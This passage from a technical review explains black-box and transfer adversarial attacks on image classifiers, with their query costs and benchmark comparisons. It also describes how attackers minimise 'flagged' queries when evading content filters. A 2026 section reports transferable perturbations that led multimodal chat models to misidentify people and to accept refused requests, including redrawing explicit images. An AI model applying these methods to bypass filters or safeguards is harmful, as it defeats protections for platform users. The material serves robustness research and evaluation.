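It is cheaper to change all the pixel values at once. The attacker adds a small amount of random noise to the image, queries the model, subtracts the same noise from the original, and queries again. The two answers give the slope of the loss along one random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, averaged many such directions, weighting each by its slope:

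$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[F(x+\sigma u_j) - F(x-\sigma u_j)\right]u_j .$$

$F$ is the probability of the target class, each $u_j$ is a fresh set of random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. The technique is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising a function without its gradient. The attacker then runs PGD as usual, using the signs of $\hat g$.

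Each of their estimates used 50 queries, or 25 random directions, for an image with 268,203 values. Such an estimate is very inaccurate. A simple calculation puts the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient at about 0.01, so the two are almost at right angles. The attack still works because the small correct part of each step adds up over hundreds of steps, while the errors mostly cancel.

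Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images, each assigned a random target class, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). It succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Estimating a single full gradient of this network by finite differences would take 46 times as many queries.

They also tried a version in which the model returned only its top class and that class's score. The attack can't start from the original image, because the model wouldn't return a score for the target class. Instead, it starts from a picture of the target class and alternates between moving it closer to the original and raising the target's score. It succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. Using a similar method, they got Google's commercial image-labelling service to label a photograph of skiers "dog", though with a larger perturbation budget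 of 0.1.

In the last version, the model returned only a label. The attack estimated a score by adding random noise to 50 copies of the image and counting how many the model still gave the target label. Each score took 50 queries, and the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million. The attack succeeded on 90% of the 100 images tested.

### Square Attack: guess and check

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up on gradients altogether. Their attack makes a random change, keeps it if it helps, and undoes it if it doesn't. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

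1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position.
3. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random, and set every value in the square to its original value plus that amount. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
4. Query the model. If the true class's lead over the best wrong class has shrunk, keep the new square. Otherwise restore what was there before.
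5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each step uses one query. Every pixel value is always changed by the maximum allowed amount, except where that would take it past black or white. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224 by 224 image, they start about 50 pixels wide and are 3 pixels wide by the end of a run of 10,000 queries.

The squares suit most image networks because the first layer of a convolutional network slides a small square filter across the picture, and a patch affects the filter most where it covers the filter completely. A 6 by 6 patch fully covers a 3 by 3 filter in 16 positions. The same 36 pixels arranged 3 by 12 do so in only 10, and scattered pixels would hardly ever do so.

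Andriushchenko and colleagues checked this by changing one part of the attack at a time on ResNet-50, an undefended ImageNet network. Changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced the average to 153, and giving each colour a single sign within the square reduced it to 73. Starting from plain random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

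They compared the attack with others on three undefended ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Bandits refines the random-direction method, and SignHunter searches for the signs of the gradient. Each cell gives the share of images on which the attack failed, then the average and median number of queries when it succeeded.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
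|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%; 957; 218 | 1.4%; 727; 136 | 2.0%; 394; 36 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%; 471; 95 | 0.1%; 129; 39 | 0.3%; 95; 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%; 197; 24 | 0.0%; 73; 11 | 0.0%; 31; 1 |

A median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. But these were easy tests, because none of the networks had a defence and the perturbation budget was more than three times the RobustBench budget for ImageNet. The attacks were also untargeted, while the NES figure of 11,550 queries is for targeted attacks, so comparing it with the 197 queries on Inception-v3 doesn't measure progress.

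Square Attack can also work against defended models, but it needs many more queries. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model, 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each left 88.25% robust accuracy, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack at the time. On a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Square Attack left 92.58%, beating the white-box record of 93.33%. It can do much better than gradient-based attacks when a model's gradients are misleading. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, which Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was not trained to resist, PGD with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 16.7%. Croce and Hein made Square Attack the only black-box attack in AutoAttack.

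### When the model returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the model's label learns almost nothing from small changes to the original image. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore starts from an image that the model already labels differently, even if it looks nothing like the original. It then moves that image step by step towards the original without letting the label change back.

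An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one starts from any picture that the model puts in the target class. At each step, the attack first moves sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original image, and checks that the label is still wrong. If so, it moves slightly towards the original and checks again. It undoes any move that fails the check.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. The boundary between two labels looks flat close up, and about half of all sideways steps from a point on a flat boundary land on the wrong-label side. If far fewer than half do, the sideways step is too long for the boundary to look flat, so the attack shortens it. The attack also shortens the step towards the original image if too many of those steps fail, and it stops when that step has shrunk to almost nothing.

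The final images were about as close to the originals as those from gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared distance was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack and a third larger than DeepFool's. DeepFool did better than Carlini and Wagner's attack here, the reverse of what Carlini and Wagner had found on CIFAR-10, so the settings clearly matter. Each final image took about 1.2 million queries, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Most of those queries were spent on the last small improvements. In one targeted example, the image already looked like a cat to a person after about 10,000 queries, while the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

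Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. They found adversarial images for both, although most needed much larger changes than those used against the ImageNet networks, and some had slightly noticeable noise.

The Boundary Attack throws away information, because a failed move also reveals where the boundary is. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures too. Suppose the current image $x_t$ lies on the boundary. The attacker adds many small random changes $u_b$ to it and records +1 when the model gives a wrong label and −1 when it gives the true one. The average

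$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b ,$$

with $\phi$ for the recorded +1 or −1 and δ for the size of the change, points away from the boundary and into the wrong-label region. It is the NES estimate with each score cut down to a single bit. It works only near the boundary, since anywhere else all the answers would be the same.

One round of HopSkipJump has three parts:

1. Search along the line between the current image and the original for the point where the label changes, by repeatedly testing the midpoint and halving the interval.
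2. Estimate the direction $\hat v$ at that point. The first round uses 100 queries for this, and the number grows with the square root of the round.
3. Jump in that direction. If the jump ends on the true-label side, halve its length until it doesn't.

The next round's search then usually meets the boundary closer to the original image. The table gives the median distance from the original after a fixed number of queries, for untargeted attacks on undefended networks. Opt, another label-only attack, measures the distance to the boundary along many directions and follows the slope of that distance.

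| Test | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| | 5,000 | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.008 |
| | 20,000 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump got within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) on around 70% of images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 distance of 9.75 corresponds to a typical change of about 6 steps out of 255 per value, and a distance of 0.84 to about half a step. Targeted attacks are much slower. The median ℓ2 distance for targeted HopSkipJump on ImageNet was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

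### Which attacks are still current?

The query counts for ZOO, NES and the Boundary Attack are out of date. They show how many queries attackers with these kinds of access once needed, and a defender who tested only against those attacks would be far too optimistic. The two 2019 attacks are less dated. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, still call Square Attack a state-of-the-art score-based method, and Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, say it is highly query-efficient in practice. One of the newer attacks they describe, BruSLeAttack from 2024, addresses the different problem of attacking under an ℓ0 budget. It replaces a few pixels with values from a fixed artificial image and uses the results of earlier replacements to decide which pixels to try next.

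Some recent gains have come from adapting an old attack to a particular defence. One type of defence distorts a model's scores so that an attacker's real progress looks like failure. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got past one such defence by switching between lowering and raising the reported loss whenever the attack stalled, which cut accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%.

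HopSkipJump is no longer the best label-only attack, at least under the ℓ∞ norm. RayS considers only perturbations that shift every value up or down by the same amount. It flips the signs in one rectangle at a time and uses a single query to check whether the new pattern crosses the boundary at a shorter distance. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found that HopSkipJump took 3,591 queries to reach a median distance of 8/255 on an undefended ImageNet network, while RayS took 328. A later attack, *ADBA* (2024), compares pairs of directions using an approximate distance to the boundary. It outperformed four leading label-only attacks in tests on six ImageNet models.

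A label gives an attacker much less information than a score does. Javeri and colleagues observe that score-based attacks typically need fewer queries and succeed more often than label-only attacks.

### What a query costs

Queries take money and time. In 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries for its detector of indecent images, after a free allowance. At that rate, 11,550 queries cost about $28 and 2.7 million cost about $6,500. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so 20,000 queries would take 11 minutes and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million would take 11 hours. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright add that a service might treat many nearly identical images as fraud and block them.

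These costs are the same for every query. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that for the systems people most want to evade, they are not. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a social network's filter can upload harmless pictures almost for free. But each time the filter recognises a banned picture, the network may slow down, suspend or close the account. They call these flagged queries, and write the cost of an attack as

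$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}} ,$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ includes the flagged queries, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

They then counted both kinds for existing label-only attacks on ImageNet, treating each picture's true class as the banned one to imitate a filter. Sign-Opt is a faster version of Opt that replaces most of its distance measurements with single yes-or-no tests. The figures are medians for reaching a median distance of 10 under ℓ2 or 8/255 under ℓ∞.

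| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Opt | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| ℓ2 | Sign-Opt | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Counting flagged queries narrows some of the gaps between attacks, but their order changes only once someone redesigns them to avoid flags. The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you can break only a few eggs. Repeated halving finds the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between two images in 10 queries, but the filter flags about half of them. Moving in small steps from the safe side towards the banned picture may take up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one.

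This trick helps only with the queries an attack uses to measure distances. Opt uses 98% of its queries for that, while HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries for yes-or-no tests of random directions, which the trick can't make safe. The stealthy version of Opt therefore makes fewer flagged queries than ordinary HopSkipJump or Sign-Opt, although plain Opt was the worst of the four ℓ2 attacks on both counts.

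A stealthy version of RayS offered the best trade-off. It made less than half as many flagged queries as ordinary RayS but two to three and a half times as many harmless ones, and it also worked on a commercial detector of indecent images. The trade-off is much worse under ℓ2. A stealthy HopSkipJump had the fewest flagged queries of all the ℓ2 attacks, 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer than the original, but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one, which may be realistic if a flagged query can get an account closed.

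Score-based attacks that start from the original picture look worse by this measure. An untargeted Square Attack stops when the label first changes, so a filter would flag every query except the last. It needs so few queries that it could still have fewer flagged than a label-only attack, but even a few dozen flagged uploads might be enough to lose the account.

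## Why do images made to fool one model often fool another?

Transfer attackers run a white-box attack on a surrogate model and send the target only the finished image, so defenders have no earlier queries to detect. The attack works only if the two models make some of the same mistakes, which they often do. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples transfer even between different kinds of classifier, such as neural networks and decision trees.

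### Training a copy from the target's own labels

An attacker with no suitable surrogate can train one on data labelled by the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* on commercial services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded the MNIST digits to each service, which automatically trained a classifier, and then used only the labels that classifier returned.

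To attack MetaMind, the researchers began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. They had the service label the digits, then trained a small network, the substitute, on the labelled images. Next they made a copy of each image, shifted it slightly along the signs of the substitute's gradient, where the substitute's output was changing fastest, and sent the new images to be labelled too. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds brought it to 6,400 labelled images.

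The substitute classified only 67% of digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's model. But MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM images made on the substitute with a budget of 0.3. When the researchers started from 150 MNIST test images instead, the rate was 84.24%. Against Amazon and Google, they used a simple linear model as the substitute and only 800 queries. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of the images, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

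These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because they include the 5% to 8% of digits that the services misclassified even without an attack. The targets were also undefended and the task was easy. But the attacker has to train the substitute only once. Papernot and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial images for each service with fewer than 10,000 queries, while the query attacks described earlier often use thousands for a single image.

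The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. In a test with 43 kinds of traffic sign, a substitute with 60% accuracy fooled the target about as often as substitutes with 71% accuracy, or more often. Papernot and colleagues also say that the substitute's design has a limited effect, though it seems to matter somewhat in their results. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, 61% to 76% of the images made using substitutes with convolutional layers, like the target's, fooled the target, compared with 43% to 54% for substitutes without them.

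### Overfitting the surrogate

Labelling enough images this way is much harder for a task like ImageNet, so attackers usually use an existing network as the surrogate. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one network, Inception-v3, and tested them on others. The budget was 16/255. Each cell gives the share of images that fooled the network.

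| Attack on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten steps | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Ten plain steps fooled the surrogate more often than one step did, but fooled every other network less often. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Here the attacker "trains" the image, and the surrogate is the only training example. Each extra step lets the attack exploit more details of the surrogate's loss that other models don't share.

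Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found an example of such a detail in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They mapped the labels that five networks gave to images around a photograph of an anemone fish. VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong labels inside the region it labelled correctly, and the other four networks did not. An attack that stops in this hole fools VGG-16 with a very small change, but the resulting image will not fool the others.

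Momentum reduces the problem by making each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives every step's gradient the same weight. The best setting for μ was about 1, which adds up all the gradients so far. Suppose the gradient entries for one pixel value over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. Without momentum, the value goes up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the value rises at every step. The attack therefore keeps to directions that raise the loss over several steps and is less likely to get stuck at a poor local maximum. The example also suggests another explanation, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Steadier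 steps produce a larger overall change, and that alone may help an image transfer.

Another remedy is to alter the image slightly before calculating each gradient. The Input Diversity method, from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros, with a chosen probability at each step. A perturbation that works only at one exact alignment of the pixels then no longer helps the attack. Transforming the image at every step makes the attack more successful on other models but less successful on the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 7.5% of images made with plain steps fooled a vision transformer, compared with 14.5% with momentum and 27.5% with momentum and resizing. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing can make transfer worse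 when the surrogate is a robust model.

The most direct way to improve transfer is to attack several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and ran the momentum attack on the average. Between 69.6% and 87.9% of the resulting images fooled a fourth network, depending on which network they had left out of the average. Averaging probabilities or losses instead of logits worked slightly less well.

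### Why a chosen label transfers less well

Getting another model to give a particular wrong label is much harder than getting it to give any wrong label. Liu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs and chose an unrelated target label for each. Attacks on a single network almost always produced the target label on that network, but did so on other networks for only 0% to 4% of images. Untargeted attacks with about the same distortion fooled other networks 61% to 95% of the time.

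Their maps of the labels around the anemone fish image may explain why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region where the label is correct, and the edges of that region were in nearly the same place for all five networks. Farther beyond those edges, the networks agreed less about the label. A targeted attack has to end inside one particular region, which may be small or missing on another network. The maps followed VGG-16's gradient in one direction and a random direction in the other, and no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across its whole map.

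When images were made to fool four networks together, a fifth network gave the target label to between 11% and 46% of them, a higher share than with single-network attacks. These images were also more distorted, with a typical change of about 30 steps out of 255 per value, compared with 23 for the single-network attacks. The four networks' regions for the target label overlapped, and the fifth network had a smaller region in much the same place.

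Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai's labelling service, which used a different set of labels. Of the targeted images made on four networks, 76% got labels unrelated to the original picture, and 18% got labels close to the target. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. A picture of a pug, altered so that classifiers would label it a sea lion, got labels including "sea seal" and "ocean". The researchers judged by eye whether labels were close, so these percentages are approximate.

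### Explanations of transfer

The simplest explanation is that the models' gradients point in similar directions. Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If the target's loss is roughly linear nearby, it rises by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx \epsilon\,\|g_{\text{target}}\|_2 \cos\theta ,$$

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Transfer should therefore work best when the target's loss is steep and the gradients are well aligned. These are two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identified in 2018, as Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, summarise their work. The third is how much the surrogate's loss varies. A complex surrogate with an uneven loss tends to lead the attack towards its own peculiarities, which is the overfitting problem again.

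Papernot and colleagues found some support for the alignment explanation. On MNIST, the signs of each substitute's gradients matched those of the target's far more often than expected by chance, especially near the centre of the image, where the digit is. They matched more often as the substitute was trained further, and less often for substitutes whose images transferred less well.

Similar decision boundaries explain the ImageNet evidence better than similar gradients do. Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients were almost at right angles, yet one large step along one network's gradient fooled another network on 75% to 93% of images. The gradients may still have been more aligned than chance, because random directions in an image with 150,528 values have a typical cosine of only about 0.003, and a cosine well above that could still look like zero in a table. But the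 steps were far too large for a linear approximation to be reliable. In the anemone-fish map, even moving against the gradient, which should at first make the correct label more certain, led to a wrong label much sooner than moving in a random direction.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that separately trained networks have similar boundaries because networks trained on similar data learn to use the same faint patterns in images. These patterns help to predict the label, but people ignore them and a small perturbation can reverse them. To test this, the researchers altered training images so that a network gave them a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, almost the whole training set looked mislabelled, yet the new network classified ordinary test photographs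 far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

The experiment is good evidence that such patterns exist and that different networks can learn them, but it doesn't show that they account for all transfer. The explanations are also compatible, because networks that rely on the same fragile patterns should have similar boundaries and perhaps partly aligned gradients.

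### Deployed chat models in 2026

Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Chat models that accept pictures answer in free text, and their developers usually keep the weights secret. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested six of these chat models: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. Some of the tests used related image generators instead.

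Their surrogates were public CLIP models. CLIP is an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content, and it is trained to match pictures with captions. The attack altered a photograph so that its numbers came close to those of a different picture or phrase. It used two standard methods, PGD and attacking several models together, and the usual budget was 8/255.

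| Test | Systems tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the public figure in 90 altered photographs | 4 | 84–96% not identified correctly; 22–54% identified as the person the attacker chose |
| Judge whether 8 altered photographs of historical events are real | 6 | 37.5–100% of answers called the event fake |
| Make a new picture of a public figure, a request normally refused (100 images) | 1 | 86% accepted |
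| Redraw explicit pictures, a request normally refused (100 images) | 3 | 70–100% accepted |

The first row shows the same gap between untargeted and targeted success that Liu and colleagues found ten years earlier. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from that row because they declined to identify anyone.

At a budget of 4/255, almost no attacked photograph led a model to name the chosen person. A careful viewer could sometimes see the perturbation at 8/255. Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise, apparently because the models read the text well, and pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255. The researchers also chose the original and target pictures by hand, and some pairings worked much better than others. A real attacker, however, could test many pairings privately and use only those that worked.

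Zhang and colleagues think the images transfer because the perturbations represent concepts, which many encoders share, more than the quirks of one model. In one demonstration, they moved random noise towards a phrase about a public figure smoking. A faint smoking figure and fragments of the words appeared in the result, and Grok 4.2 turned it into a realistic picture of the scene. This goes a little beyond the 2019 account, since a person could see some of these patterns. This is only one example, and outsiders can't inspect most of the encoders involved. But the explanation fits the finding that images designed to make a chat model break its rules transfer much less reliably than images designed to make it misread a picture.

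### What a failed transfer attack shows

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because the surrogate or the method may be at fault. Dong and colleagues tested a network trained on adversarial examples from several models. Images made with plain gradient steps on one undefended network fooled it 6.4% of the time. Images made with a momentum attack on six other networks, two of them defended in the same way, fooled it 40.3% of the time. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap for DiffPure, a purification defence. With the same surrogate and budget, plain gradient steps succeeded on 8.7% of images and the strongest attack on 88.9%.

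Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST model on FGSM images with a budget of 0.3, and images made on a substitute fooled it only 1.31% of the time. They concluded that this kind of training stops the substitute attack. But the attack also used FGSM, so the result doesn't rule out the weakness to PGD that Mądry and colleagues later found in such networks.

Trying more surrogates helps, but Cox and Bunzel argue that no practical set could cover every adversarial example that might transfer. They recommend including some surrogates that process images much as the target does and some that process them very differently, though they have not yet tested how well this works.

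A successful transfer attack is more informative, particularly if it beats a white-box attack on the same model. When Papernot and colleagues trained their MNIST model with a smaller budget of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3, FGSM on the model itself succeeded on 10.12% of images, while images made on the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. A white-box attacker could have used those images too, so the 10.12% reflected a weak attack rather than a robust model.

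## How are attacks compared on image datasets, and how far can the comparisons be trusted?

Most papers that propose an attack report that it beats earlier ones, but each uses its own models, perturbation budget and number of steps. A reader can't tell which attack is stronger if one succeeds 99% of the time against an undefended network at a budget of 13/255 and another succeeds 50% of the time against a defended network at 8/255. Benchmarks address this by running many attacks under the same conditions, though it is hard to define which conditions count as the same.

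### Curves instead of single figures

In their 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. All but two of the models had some defence. For each attack and model, they drew two curves instead of reporting a single accuracy figure. One shows how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, with the number of steps or queries held fixed. The other shows how it falls as the attacker takes more steps or queries, with the budget held fixed. If one model drops to zero accuracy after 10 steps and another after 100, the second curve shows the difference, whereas the final accuracy is zero for both.

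Minimum-norm attacks give the first curve directly. For attacks that need a budget set in advance, Dong and colleagues searched for the smallest budget that worked for each image individually.

Which of two models is more accurate under attack can depend on the perturbation budget. Under white-box attack, a model trained with TRADES was more accurate than one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method at a budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. Both models were trained against a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, so 0.15 is nearly five times their training budget.

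Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that the ranking of newer defences also changes with the attack budget. They ranked 30 defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. This is less of a problem for fixed-budget leaderboards such as RobustBench than it sounds, because only one pair of models swapped places beyond the standard ℓ∞ budget. Most of the movement under that norm therefore apparently happened at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy has more influence on the order.

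The choice of norm made a larger difference. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranked first of 20 under that norm when Scionis and colleagues scored the whole curve, but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 (which adds up the sizes of all the changes) and 16th under ℓ2.

### White-box and black-box attacks on the same models

Dong and colleagues also ran white-box, score-based and transfer attacks on the same eight CIFAR-10 models. The best score-based attack did about as well as the white-box attacks on most of the models, and the transfer attacks did much worse. The table gives accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 under the strongest attack of each type.

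| Model | Clean | White-box | Score-based | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% | 70.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Convex (certified training) | 66.3% | 32.9% | 33.1% | 55.3% |
| DeepDefense (training with a penalty) | 79.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 58.9% |
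| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 86.1% | 23.5% | 48.6% | 59.8% |
| ADP (several networks trained to differ) | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% | 70.4% |

On five of the eight models, the white-box and score-based figures are within one point of each other. The score-based attacker could send up to 20,000 queries per image, so attacking without the weights took many more queries but reduced success very little. RSE is the exception. Its outputs change at random between queries, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a change to the image has helped.

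On the JPEG and ADP models, the score-based attack did better than the white-box attacks. Anyone with the weights can also run a query attack, so the white-box attacks must have been too weak. The second row may show the same weakness, since Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% accuracy for their own model under 20 steps of PGD, 2.5 points below the figure here. Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for every defence and left the study of those settings to later work.

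The score-based column depends heavily on one attack, 𝒩ATTACK, which learns a normal distribution around the image so that samples from it are likely to fool the model. With the same query limit, 𝒩ATTACK reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 48.6%, while NES reduced it only to 65.5%. If the comparison had included only NES, black-box attackers would have looked far weaker than white-box ones.

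The transfer column probably understates what transfer attacks can do. Its images were made on a single surrogate, the TRADES model, except when TRADES was the target and the other adversarially trained model was used. Against the undefended network, the median perturbation that worked was 0.049 for the best transfer attack and 0.002 for the best white-box attack (about 12 and 0.5 steps out of 255). The medians were much closer against Mądry and colleagues' model, at 0.055 and 0.030.

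The table omits label-only attacks because the two that Dong and colleagues tested work only under ℓ2. Against these two attacks, the defences behaved much as they did against score-based attacks, and RSE was again more resistant than the rest.

### How close does a gradient attack come to the best result?

The top-ranked attack in a comparison may still be weak. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how close each gradient attack comes to the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Nobody knows that perturbation for a real network, so the benchmark uses the smallest one that any of its attacks found for each image.

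One comparison covered 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. The attacks were run against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, and seven of the nine models were defended. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. Forward and backward passes counted separately, so this limit allowed 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

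The score compares areas under the curve of accuracy against budget. Write $\rho_0$ for the model's clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ for the budget at which the best-known perturbations reduce accuracy to zero. If $A$ is the area under the attack's own curve up to $\epsilon_0$, and $A^*$ is the area under the best-known curve, the score is

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - A^*} .$$

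Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and the best-known perturbations break every image by a budget of 10. An attack that achieved nothing would leave accuracy at 90% for every budget up to 10, so the area under its curve would be 900. If the best-known curve has an area of 300 and the attack's curve has an area of 420, the attack scores (900 − 420) / (900 − 300), or 80%. The same attack's score can fall later if a better attack lowers the best-known curve.

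On the CIFAR-10 models, targeted Auto-PGD had the highest average score under ℓ∞, at 97.6%, followed by the untargeted version at 97.5%. One-step FGSM scored 62.9%. Under ℓ2, Auto-PGD and DDN tied for first at 92.9%. DDN is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately. The best ℓ0 attack, σ-zero, scored 98.4%. None of these top-scoring attacks used a fixed step size, which fits what Croce and Hein found when they designed Auto-PGD.

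More surprisingly, versions of the same attack scored very differently. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in a library called ART scored about 26%. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, and the original starts from one. Cinà and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation budget at which each attack would succeed, and ART's five starts used up the 2,000 passes allowed before the search reached small budgets. The extra starts would help in an ordinary test at one fixed budget with no cap on passes, so the low score doesn't mean that ART's code is wrong.

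The original Auto-PGD did badly on ImageNet, scoring 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used the DLR loss by default. The choice of loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

Some implementations had errors. One library's DeepFool crashed on certain batches of images, and the original code for an attack called BB crashed unless its starting points fooled the model on every image. An easy way to catch many of these problems is to check that an attack succeeds on every image when the perturbation has no limit. Foolbox's version of BB succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞. A paper that used one of the weaker implementations as its baseline could report a large improvement without having improved on the attack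 itself.

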